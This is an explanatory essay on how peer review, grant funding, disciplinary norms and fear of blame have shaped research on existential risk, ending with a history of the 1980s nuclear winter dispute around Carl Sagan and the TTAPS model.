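# How academic politics has shaped research on existential risk

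## Existential risk as a research subject, and who decides whether it is taken seriously

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. An asteroid impact large enough to kill everyone is one example. Existential risks are the extreme end of a wider class called global catastrophic risks, which are risks of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would count as a global catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. Since about 2000, a small research field called existential risk studies has developed to study such risks together rather than one by one.

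Researchers still disagree about how to define existential and global catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, list several definitions and call none of them settled. One early threshold for a global catastrophe was 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation raised it to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, and in 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter. These thresholds are fairly arbitrary, but the choice between them affects which events count as global catastrophes. By the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 100 million people, about 5.4% of the world's population, which is ten times the early threshold for deaths but below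 the two later ones.

Evidence influences which existential risks academics study, funders pay for and the public believes in, but so do the people in universities who decide what counts as serious work. The two influences are hard to tell apart.

### Who holds power over a research topic

Several groups influence whether academics treat a topic as respectable, and none of them decides it alone. Departments hire and promote, and because most cover a single discipline, a candidate whose work falls between two disciplines may have no obvious advocate. Expert referees advise journal editors on whether to publish a manuscript. Grant panels choose which proposals to fund. Administrators accept or refuse donations and can open or close research centres. Peers confer reputation through citations, invitations and gossip. A topic can survive hostility from one of these groups, but probably not from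 all of them for long.

The philosopher of science Adrian Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that most of the powers over researchers' careers push them towards safe topics. He builds on a history by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. When science became a profession in the nineteenth century, scientists came to depend on their peers' approval for their living. After the Second World War, governments moved to competitive grants, which peers also judge and which usually require applicants to say in advance what they will find out. Then came very large laboratories, where a director who pursues a strange idea also puts the staff's careers at risk.

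Young researchers' poor job prospects make this worse. Currie cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature* which estimated that three or four in every hundred British PhD students end up with a permanent university post. With those odds, researchers have good reason to pick a topic that the next hiring committee will recognise. Currie also uses the philosopher Huw Price's idea of a "reputation trap", a subject so disreputable that even open-minded interest in it can damage a respected scientist's standing.

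Currie had colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has some stake in the conclusion. He also describes his argument as informal. He explains why universities might be expected to neglect odd subjects but does not measure bias against novel work, which other researchers have tried to do.

### Boundary work, cumulative advantage, tribes and undone science

Sociologists have several names for the ways academics sort research into serious and unserious. The oldest is boundary work, in which scientists mark some claims or people as outside science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, described how scientists protect their authority, money or independence by crediting science with whatever characteristics will exclude a particular rival. These characteristics can change with the rival. The Victorian physicist John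 Tyndall presented science as empirical when he argued against the Church and as theoretical when he argued against engineers. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was dishonest, since science is both. He also expected scientists to use the same tactics between disciplines, not only between science and non-science.

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of recognition and money to go to those who already have them. It is also called the Matthew effect, though the sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, used that name only for credit from peers. He gives the example of two papers that the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote together and published back to back, with the order of their names swapped. The paper that listed the better-known Lewontin first collected about 525 citations, and the other about 310. Fame may not explain the whole gap, because one paper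 set out a method and the other its results. A new subject usually starts without famous names, so a single eminent supporter can help it a great deal.

Disciplinary tribes are disciplines seen as communities, each with its own habits of thought, social rules and ways of training newcomers. Tony Becher described them in *Academic Tribes and Territories* (1989), based on interviews with academics in Britain and the United States, as his later co-author Paul Trowler (2014) recounts. Trowler came to think that local departments and universities shape a tribe, as does its subject matter. A commentary on the book in Inside Higher Ed raises the concern that departments hire whoever fits their existing culture. But Becher noticed that small specialisms often break with the norms of their parent discipline and find allies in other disciplines.

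Undone science is research that social movements or civil society groups think worth doing but that nobody has funded or finished. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) traces these gaps to the elites who set the agendas of public and private funders, and reports that scientists who do the missing work anyway can lose standing. In one case, regulators tested chlorinated chemicals one at a time, while campaigners wanted them to treat the whole class as suspect and wanted research into alternatives. An industry representative with a commercial interest in the chemicals engaged in boundary work, replying that judging them as a class would turn "non-science" into science.

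*Undone Science* draws three of its four cases from health and the environment, and leaves open whether the idea applies to other fields. It applies imperfectly to existential risk, because Frickel and colleagues mostly have in mind poorly funded groups confronting wealthy industries, whereas research on existential risk later found some very rich patrons.

### Why existential risk fits these arrangements badly

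Work on existential risk tends to have little academic legibility, meaning that it is hard for people in an established discipline to judge by their usual standards.

Part of the trouble is that existential risk has no home discipline. Human extinction through nuclear war, for example, is a question for physicists, climate scientists, agronomists and deterrence scholars. Sundaram and Mani found few academic journals, if any, devoted to the field, and they note that much of its output circulates as reports, online forum posts or shared documents. They found only 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in a search of the Scopus database up to 2024. Those counts are rough, because the search misses the informal work and picks up unrelated papers, such as those on existential risks to an industry. Still, a hiring committee that counts articles in leading journals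 will not find many. As Currie points out, leading journals mostly publish work on the central questions of their own discipline, so interdisciplinary work ends up in less prestigious venues and brings its authors less credit.

Researchers who study existential risk also have few observations to work from. Geologists can estimate how often asteroids hit and volcanoes erupt from the craters and ash they left, but a new technology has no such record, and human extinction has never happened. The shortage affects even arguments about volcanoes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. In 2022, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani accused him of severe underestimation and put the risk of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. The two figures are for different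 events. Geologists can check Cassidy and Mani's against past eruptions, but they can't check Ord's in the same way, because no eruption has wiped out humanity.

Feedback is slow or absent as well. A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether the forecast was right, but a researcher who warns of a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening per century has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of seeing it during a forty-year career. The researcher will almost certainly retire without learning whether the estimate was right or wrong by a factor of ten. If governments act on the warning and nothing happens, the result looks the same as a false alarm. Currie worries that the public may take an early, shaky result too seriously and act rashly, or lose faith after several predictions appear to fail.

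Finally, the subject reminds people of prophecy. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces how recently the end of humanity became a scientific question. Most scientists did not accept that any species could die out until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that mammoths and mastodons had gone extinct, and religion dominated thinking about humanity's fate until the nineteenth century. Novelists and poets took up the topic before most scientists did. Lord Byron wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet, an early scheme for planetary defence.

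The association also distorts thinking. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term existential risk, has warned of a "good-story bias", in which people give too much credence to disasters that would make a good plot and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. So sceptics who distrust the subject because it seems cinematic have a reason beyond snobbery.

### The rival explanation, and three checks

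Another possible explanation for all of this is that academics were unenthusiastic about these risks because the case for taking them seriously was weak. A referee who asks for observations and finds none, or a panel that turns down a project whose success nobody could recognise, may be doing the job properly. Most of the features that make existential risk a poor fit for universities also make claims about it hard to support.

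The best-known example of exclusion in Gieryn's article fits this reading quite well. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The city's anatomists wanted to exclude them and succeeded. The university denied a chair to George Combe, the leading phrenologist, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a section. The anatomists had reputations and a field to protect, but they also had the better argument. Combe held that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. When the philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one.

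Showing that gatekeepers had something to gain does not show that they were wrong. Frickel and colleagues allow for this by borrowing a distinction from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Campaigners may see a gap in knowledge as worth filling, while researchers see it as not worth the effort or as dangerous to fill. Calling the gap "undone science" does not settle which group is right.

However, neglect can also cause weak evidence. If nobody will fund a subject because the evidence is thin, nobody collects more, and the evidence is still thin ten years later. Sceptics who are right that the evidence is weak can therefore be partly responsible for its weakness.

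Three checks help separate the explanations, and they apply to each case below, from the nuclear winter dispute of the 1980s to the closure of two Oxford institutes in 2024 and 2025.

1. Did reception change when the evidence did not? If a topic becomes respectable soon after a large gift or an endorsement from someone famous, with no new data or argument in between, then something other than evidence probably moved opinion. If opinion shifts after a new measurement, that favours the rival explanation. The dates need care, since academics can take years to read and absorb an argument that was good from the start.

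2. Did similar evidence fare differently in different disciplines? Physicists and economists might look at equally uncertain models and reach opposite verdicts on whether the work belongs in a journal. That would point towards the customs of the tribe. The weak spot is the word "similar", because two bodies of evidence are never quite alike, and disciplines sometimes have sound reasons for different standards.

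3. What reasons did decision-makers record at the time? Referees' reports, rejection letters and committee minutes are better guides than memoirs, in which everyone turns out to have been far-sighted. Universities and journals keep many of these papers confidential, and a polite technical objection can cover a dislike of the whole subject. The reasons can also be thoroughly mixed. The critics of phrenology left behind Hamilton's measurements, complaints about Combe's religious ambitions, and an article in the *Edinburgh Review* that called the subject "trash". Only the measurements bear on whether phrenology was true.

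## How peer review, grants and reputation treat unfamiliar research

Researchers have long complained that peer reviewers mark down unusual ideas. The complaint is hard to test, because a low score looks the same whether the reviewer disliked an idea for being strange or noticed a real flaw.

### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided part of this problem by running their study within a real grant competition. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school as reviewers, only some of whom had published on these diseases. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research",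 which produced 2,130 scores. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's names.

In an ordinary grant round, administrators pick reviewers to suit the proposal, so it is hard to separate the reviewer's effect from the project's. Here, reviewers were assigned to proposals at random.

Reviewers who had published on these diseases were harsher, giving scores 0.37 points lower on average than those who had not. The team also used the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers to measure how far each reviewer's own work was from each proposal. The most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults, and they found no pattern suggesting that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

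This finding complicates the idea that academics defend their own discipline against outsiders. Proposals on existential risk often have no specialist to review them, and on this evidence a reviewer from a distant field might be kinder than a close colleague.

Highly novel proposals, by contrast, scored lower. The team counted a proposal as more novel the more it paired keywords that no paper in PubMed, the main database of medical research, had paired before. The most novel proposal was predicted to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. Almost all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more ordinary ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

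The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance, however. Experimenters can assign reviewers at random but not novelty, and novel proposals differ from conventional ones in many other ways. The team therefore adjusted for the applicant's publications and citations, the topic, and features of the text such as the number of references. They had that information only for applicants from the host university, which cut the sample to 689 scores. The adjustments explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as knowing which proposal was being scored, so hidden differences in quality could explain little of it. Even so, the team could not rule out the rival explanation that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

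Reviewers also disagreed a great deal, and differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of either prejudice or a bad project. Even so, Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

### Proposals that cross disciplines

Most work on existential risk also combines disciplines, which is a second handicap. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to one Australian Research Council scheme over five years. The scheme covers the arts and humanities as well as the sciences. They scored each proposal on how it divided its work among fields and how different those fields are, so a project joining physics to philosophy would count as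 more interdisciplinary than one joining two branches of physics.

The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the lower its chance of funding. The pattern held after accounting for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution. According to a summary by Nature Asia, it also did not depend on the year of application.

The Australian data include successful and failed applications from a whole funding scheme, so they are good evidence that interdisciplinary applicants do worse, but much poorer evidence about why. Bammer's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* suggests that reviewers trained in one discipline may be badly equipped to judge how a project will combine several. But combining disciplines is also difficult, and many of the proposals may have been weak. Nobody assigned the reviewers at random, so the data can't separate these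 explanations.

### Citations, dead stars and a result in the other direction

Unusual papers that do get published tend to win recognition slowly. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied research articles from 2001 across all the sciences. They called a paper novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely pairings. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1% in the long run, but they received fewer citations in their first few years and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Many of their eventual citations came from outside their own field.

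A hiring committee that counts recent citations would therefore undervalue novel papers. But these papers also varied more in how well they did, so a department with one post to fill may reasonably prefer the safer candidate, even if science as a whole would gain from more risk-taking.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

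This bears on the first of the three checks, because a star's death changes who is active in the field but not the evidence. Few of the stars sat on grant panels or edited journals when they died, so most of the newcomers had probably stayed away without anyone rejecting them. But 8% is a modest effect, and it comes from well-funded fields with established leaders, while existential risk research had no such leaders in its early years.

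*Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found evidence against the complaint that peer review penalises novelty. The study used confidential records of submissions to 49 journals, 47 in the physical sciences and two in biology (*Cell* and *Cell Reports*). Like Wang and colleagues, it measured novelty by unusual combinations in the reference list. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novelty even among papers with similar referees' reports.

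One reason reviewers penalised novelty in a grant competition but rewarded it at journals may be that journal reviewers see finished work, while grant panels have to judge work that hasn't been done yet. Self-selection may also contribute, since scientists choose where to send their papers and may never submit the oddest ones to *Cell*. The two studies also measure different things, and a paper that cites an unusual mixture of journals can still be recognisable as cell biology.

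In the same journal records, manuscripts with mostly conventional references had an even larger advantage, of about 16 percentage points between the top and bottom fifths. Editors seem to like surprising ideas set within a familiar literature. That would give people with a strange subject a good reason to write conventional papers about it, as early existential risk researchers at Oxford felt pressure to do.

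### Currie's case for a more adventurous science

These studies test only part of Currie's argument. He claims that scientific careers reward caution and that caution is a mistake in research on existential risk.

Currie frames both claims in terms of searching for solutions. In a "cold" search, a researcher works methodically through possibilities close to what is already known, while in a "hot" search the researcher jumps to distant ones, including some that look unpromising. He calls a scientific community creative if it is likely to explore widely. He admits that his account does not clearly separate creative communities from chaotic ones, which might also fit this definition.

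Cold searching is often the right policy, because a field that already knows roughly where the answers are wastes money by looking elsewhere. Currie thinks existential risk is different, partly because so many of the events have no precedent and partly because their effects would pass through systems that are hard to isolate and study. An extreme solar flare, for example, would knock out satellites and damage the ozone layer, but the death toll would depend on what then happened to trade, transport, medicine and government, each of which affects the others. Researchers also do not know whether they have listed all the dangers, or which questions about them will be fruitful.

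He compares existential risk researchers to palaeontologists, who also have scraps of evidence about events they can't repeat. He thinks palaeontologists succeed by speculating freely, borrowing methods from any field and using each guess to find something they can check. He wants a science of existential risk to work the same way and to be "well-adapted", meaning that its rewards encourage the kind of work its problems require.

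The grant studies give some support to Currie's first claim, at least for the most novel proposals and for projects that cross disciplines, but the journal records count against a general version of it. Even if grant panels were thoroughly cautious, that would not show that the scientific community lacks creativity. Currie defines creativity for whole communities, and cautious individuals can form an adventurous community if they start from widely separated places. He cites models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists explore more when they see less of each other's results, because they don't all adopt the same idea early on. A study of one grant competition can't show how widely the scientific community is searching.

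None of the data bear on the second claim, that existential risk needs hot searches. The claim is plausible for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but the useful work on others, such as finding and tracking asteroids, is very methodical. Currie's remedy is also in tension with the sceptics' complaint, because it would have a field that already struggles to test its claims make bolder ones. The palaeontologists can reasonably make bold claims because later fossil finds may prove them wrong.

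Currie calls his list of the causes of scientific caution speculative and surely incomplete, and he offers no detailed programme of reform. He points to experiments already under way, such as grants from the US National Science Foundation for exploratory work and the journal *PLOS ONE*'s policy of publishing any study with sound methods. Because such experiments put people's careers at risk, he thinks they should come with safety nets.

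### A warning that will probably look wrong

Scientists who study a danger may also have to warn people about it, which has its own drawbacks. Currie notes that raising safety concerns about a new technology can scare researchers and funding away from the whole field, which will displease colleagues. Even if colleagues don't object, a scientist weighing the likely gains and losses has reason not to speak up.

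Suppose a virologist calculates a 1 in 100 chance, over the next ten years, of an outbreak that would kill 50 million people. A vaccine programme costing 10 billion dollars would prevent it. The expected number of deaths is 500,000 (50 million divided by 100), so the programme costs 20,000 dollars per expected death prevented, which is cheap by the standards of public safety in rich countries. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) states the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

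So the virologist should speak up. But there is a 99% chance that no outbreak would have come anyway, and the government will then have spent 10 billion dollars with no visible result. If the virologist loses one unit of reputation for looking wrong, being proved right would have to bring more than 99 units for the warning to improve the virologist's reputation on average.

The public should conclude very little from ten quiet years, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the virologist's warning was foolish. Suppose people began by thinking it equally likely that the virologist was sound and the true risk over the decade was 1 in 100, or that the virologist was an alarmist and the true risk was 1 in 10,000. A quiet decade was 99% likely in the first case and 99.99% likely in the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the virologist was sound should fall only from 50% to about 49.75%.

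But by the same arithmetic, a person would have to issue about 230 separate warnings of this kind, none of which came true, before the odds reached ten to one that they were an alarmist. No scientist issues that many, so the public has almost no way to identify an alarmist by waiting. Punishing everyone whose warnings don't come true is a crude substitute. It is unfair to the sound virologist, but without any penalty for false alarms, people would issue many more warnings.

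### Experiments on the fear of crying wolf

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) used ten studies with 5,342 participants in total to test whether people anticipate this kind of blame.

In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Half were told that their names would be public, and half that they could warn anonymously and decision-makers would still take them seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 when named and 5.25 when anonymous. Fear of blame therefore made people less willing to warn, though the public average was still above the scale's midpoint of 4.

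That study could not rule out that people prefer anonymity for any warning, so a second study varied the odds. Some of the 539 participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing 1 million. The expected deaths are almost the same. Participants could give up a quarter of a month's income to keep their names off the warning, and they were more willing to do this for the unlikely storm (3.67 against 3.24). A version in China found the same general reluctance to be named, and Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity whatever the odds.

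Caviola and colleagues then surveyed people who might really have to give warnings. They asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning about two AI risks, one unlikely and severe, the other likely and moderate, and to treat both as equally important to prepare for. The researchers expected more criticism for warning about the unlikely one (3.56 versus 2.96). Among 498 elected local policymakers in the United States, the preference for anonymity was also stronger when the threat to their town's revenue was large and improbable.

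The fear of being blamed for a false alarm has some basis. Judges and lawyers rated a decision to warn as less justified when the danger failed to appear, even though the person warning could not have known the outcome. Hiring committees probably judge warnings the same way, since even people who weigh evidence for a living do.

People were more willing to warn of a danger when others had already done so or when there was objective evidence. Those who warned of a danger but said it was unlikely received less blame afterwards than those who gave no probability. There tends to be little objective evidence about existential risks, and somebody has to be the first to warn of them. When the astronomer Carl Sagan did so for nuclear winter, his reputation became part of the dispute.

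These experiments used imagined situations, and nobody's job depended on the answers. Several of the differences are under half a point. The experiments show that people expect a warning about something unlikely to count against them, and that observers do rate them lower for it. They don't measure how many real scientists have kept quiet for this reason, and people who keep quiet are hard to count.

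### Why people may ignore an honest expert

*Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2021) uses a five-step mathematical model to argue that even if the expert overcomes these fears and tells the truth, the public may still have good reason to ignore the warning. Colo's example is climate change, though he thinks the argument extends to other rare or unprecedented events.

1. A number of contributors, N, each choose how much to emit. A contributor who emits an amount e gains e from it. Everyone also suffers damage from everyone's emissions, equal to (s/β) times the sum of e^β over all contributors. Here s is the severity of climate change, and β, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply damage rises with emissions. Contributors know only that s lies somewhere between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with every value in between equally likely.

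2. An expert learns the true severity and sends everyone a message about it. The message costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Game theorists call this "cheap talk".

3. Each contributor weighs the private gain against the damage to himself alone, and so emits (1/s)^(1/(β−1)), using his best estimate of s. The expert cares about everyone's welfare. She counts the damage to all N people and would like each of them to emit only (1/(Ns))^(1/(β−1)). In effect, she wants people to behave as if climate change were N times as severe as it is.

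4. The contributors know this about her. They can see that she would be tempted to exaggerate, so they discount what she tells them.

5. For any information to get through, there must be some threshold of severity at which the expert would be equally happy to report "above" or "below". Contributors who hear "above" will assume a severity halfway between the threshold and b. If that halfway figure is less than N times the threshold, they will still emit more than she wants. She would then always choose the more alarming message, and nobody would believe it. So the threshold can be no higher than b/(2N−1). Once N reaches ½(1 + b/a), that limit is no higher than a, the lowest severity possible, and no threshold works.

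If the worst case is nine times as severe as the mildest, for example, five contributors are enough for communication to fail completely. With two or more contributors, it also fails whenever damage rises no faster than the square of emissions. In either case, people act on what they believed before the expert spoke. She loses credibility even if she has never lied, because her good intentions give her a motive to exaggerate that her listeners don't share.

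Colo's commentary says that communication is impossible even with two listeners when the lowest possible damage is close to zero. This is a slip, and it matters for speculative risks. His formula implies the reverse, that the closer the lowest possible damage is to zero, the more listeners it takes for communication to fail. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) extends the model to a wider range of damage functions and gets the direction right. It shows that, under mild assumptions, communication fails when each person's expected damage is at most n times the lowest possible damage, where n is the number of people. Larger audiences and narrower uncertainty both make failure more likely.

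A danger that might turn out to be nothing does not meet that condition, because n times almost zero is still almost zero. The condition guarantees failure when it holds, but failure is still possible when it doesn't, so Colo and Pommey do not settle what happens with the most speculative risks. An expert on such a risk may have a better chance of being heard than the name Cassandra suggests.

In the model, even unprejudiced listeners could ignore a correct and well-supported warning because they can't check it and think the speaker has a reason to exaggerate it. Grant reviewers could react similarly, knowing that an applicant who believes humanity is in danger has a strong motive to make the danger sound pressing. Applying the model to grant panels is conjecture, because it describes a public deciding how much to emit.

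It also leaves out most of what scientists do to earn trust. The expert speaks once, so she can't build a track record, and she has no data that other experts could inspect. Colo accepts that real communication includes mechanisms that let some information through. To support the general idea, Colo and Pommey cite experiments by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, in which people's beliefs about a source's expertise and interests were enough to predict whether they found the source credible.

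Colo's 2022 version of *Cassandra's Curse* and the *Crying wolf* paper both appeared in the working-paper series of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which also published several papers on the moral importance of the far future. An institute with those interests has reason to sympathise with people who warn of remote dangers. That sympathy may influence the choice of questions, though the algebra and the survey results do not depend on it.

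### The missing test

None of these studies sampled proposals on existential risk. The 2.67-point penalty for novelty comes from proposals about hormone diseases, which everyone in the competition agreed were real and worth treating. A panel might be harsher on a proposal about human extinction because the subject seems disreputable, or more generous because the stakes are so high. The Australian data don't show which, because they combine projects from every field.

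Researchers could fairly easily test whether mentioning the end of civilisation changes how reviewers score a proposal. They could write proposals on, say, crop failure after a volcanic eruption, each in two versions that differ only in that mention, and send them to randomly chosen reviewers. Because the science would be identical, any difference in scores would come from the label. The test would work less well for risks that no established discipline studies, since there would be no respectable version to compare. For those risks, the evidence has to come from how scientists, editors and funders responded to particular warnings.

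## Nuclear winter and the standing of the scientists who warned of it, 1983 to 2026

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill much of the Earth for months or years. Five scientists published the first detailed calculation in 1983. Critics attacked both their model and the way the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the five, publicised the results. Other scientists have since repeated the calculation with much better models, so it is easier here than in most cases to distinguish academic politics from evidence.

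### How smoke could cool the Earth

A nuclear explosion over a city ignites buildings, fuel and plastics, which give off black soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But a very intense fire can carry some of it towards the stratosphere, above the weather, where sunlight heats it and makes it rise further. Soot at that height can stay up for years, absorbing sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground.

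The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to this smoke in 1982, but did not estimate how far temperatures would fall. The next year, in *Nuclear winter*, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan estimated the cooling using models built to study volcanic eruptions. The group, soon known as TTAPS after their initials, had to assume how many weapons each side would use and on what targets, how much would burn, how much smoke the fires would make and how high it would rise.

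Their main scenario was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT). About a month later, land temperatures fell to around −20°C, and they stayed below normal for some 300 days. In many of the large wars they simulated, only a few per cent of normal daylight reached the ground. Even 100 megatons could have large effects if the bombs fell on cities.

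The results depend heavily on the amount of smoke, because light fades exponentially as it passes through an absorbing layer. Ignoring scattering, the fraction of sunlight that reaches the ground is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of soot overhead. If τ is 3.5, about 3% gets through. With half as much soot, τ is 1.75 and about 17% gets through, nearly six times as much. Nobody in 1983 knew the amount of smoke to within a factor of two, and TTAPS called their results "necessarily imprecise".

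### A magazine article before the scientific paper

Toon and Pollack worked at a NASA research centre. According to Kurtulik's profile of the climate scientist Alan Robock, written for Rutgers University, NASA would not let the team use the words "nuclear war" in a conference talk, and the talk was cancelled. The team then adopted "nuclear winter", a phrase Turco had coined.

Carl Sagan and his colleagues circulated a long draft of their nuclear winter study in March 1983, and in April about a hundred scientists reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The public heard about the findings on 30 October, when *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, published Sagan's cover story, in which he wrote that human extinction seemed a real possibility. A two-day public conference in Washington followed. *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December.

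The organisers wanted press coverage of the conference and got it. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes one of the conference's promoters as saying that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada "quickly ran out of news" and needed something else to write about. Sagan (1983) also set out the policy implications in *Foreign Affairs*, citing the *Science* paper as "in press". He wanted both superpowers to cut their arsenals of tens of thousands of warheads below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, which he put at between 500 and 2,000.

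Many colleagues disliked the decision to go public early. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, judge that it caused more controversy than the modelling did. They suggest that Sagan's poor health may have made him impatient, and that he may have learned from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who organised the conference with him and had already written a bestseller about overpopulation.

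The objection to Sagan's timing was reasonable, though critics sometimes overstated it, since experts had already examined the work in private. But other scientists had no published paper to check while millions of people were reading about extinction. Waiting would have done the public very little harm, because no government was going to dismantle its arsenal in those eight weeks.

### What was wrong with the first calculation

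TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single vertical column and so has no winds to carry warm air from the sea to the land. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 reappraisal by Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the 1983 figures as first-order estimates that assumed annual average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately. Critics complained that the model handled feedbacks poorly and did not realistically represent rain washing out the smoke.

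Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, were the most influential technical critics. They used a three-dimensional model that included seasons and the heat that oceans keep supplying to the continents. Cooling was much milder than TTAPS had found, and a winter war did less additional damage than a summer one. Thompson and Schneider (1986) published *Nuclear winter reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made his case for disarmament, and concluded that the chance of the apocalyptic outcomes was now vanishingly small. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn", but this made the result sound gentler than it was. A few degrees of cooling at the wrong time can ruin a harvest, and Thompson and Schneider still expected harm to crops in countries far from the fighting.

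Later work did not refute the nuclear winter hypothesis, though it did not revive the most extreme claims. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a great deal of military research, counts eleven comprehensive studies from the Cold War period by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Many found less drastic cooling than TTAPS had, though most still found serious global effects. Improved models in the early 1990s gave average land cooling of 10 to 20°C. A 2007 study that put a similarly large amount of smoke into a modern climate model found global cooling of 7 to 8°C that lasted for years, with about 4°C remaining after a decade.

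The most extreme claims rightly lost ground when Thompson and Schneider published results from a better model.

### Attacks on motive

Other critics attacked the scientists' honesty. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped found the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and was promoting Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the theory was dead. He opened with Sagan's statement in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other predictions do.

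At least two of these critics are hard to dismiss as defenders of the arms race. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a prominent supporter of arms control, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post that collects some of the harshest remarks, quotes both men. It is hostile to the theory and picks its quotations accordingly.

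Teller's laboratory had meanwhile reached conclusions fairly close to Sagan's. In August 1983, before the *Parade* article, a Livermore team wrote an internal report on a war with about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 megatons. They estimated that average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere would drop by 5 to 10°C, and by up to 30°C in some continental areas. They stressed the uncertainties and spoke of cooling rather than freezing, but described their results as in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a National Security Archive article reposted by Portside, describes how the archive obtained the report and then made the Department of Energy release its authors' names. Teller himself conceded in print that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter.

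Histories of the dispute make it hard to divide the participants into scientists and politicians. Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), describes critics who thought the work unreliable, and some who thought a climatic disaster only added to an already long list of reasons to avoid nuclear war. Paul Rubinson, in *The global effects of nuclear winter* (2014), covers the politics in both superpowers. Soviet officials cited nuclear winter against the American idea of a limited nuclear war, while Reagan used it to justify his missile defences. Defence Secretary Weinberger's 1985 report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, treated nuclear winter as another argument for existing policy.

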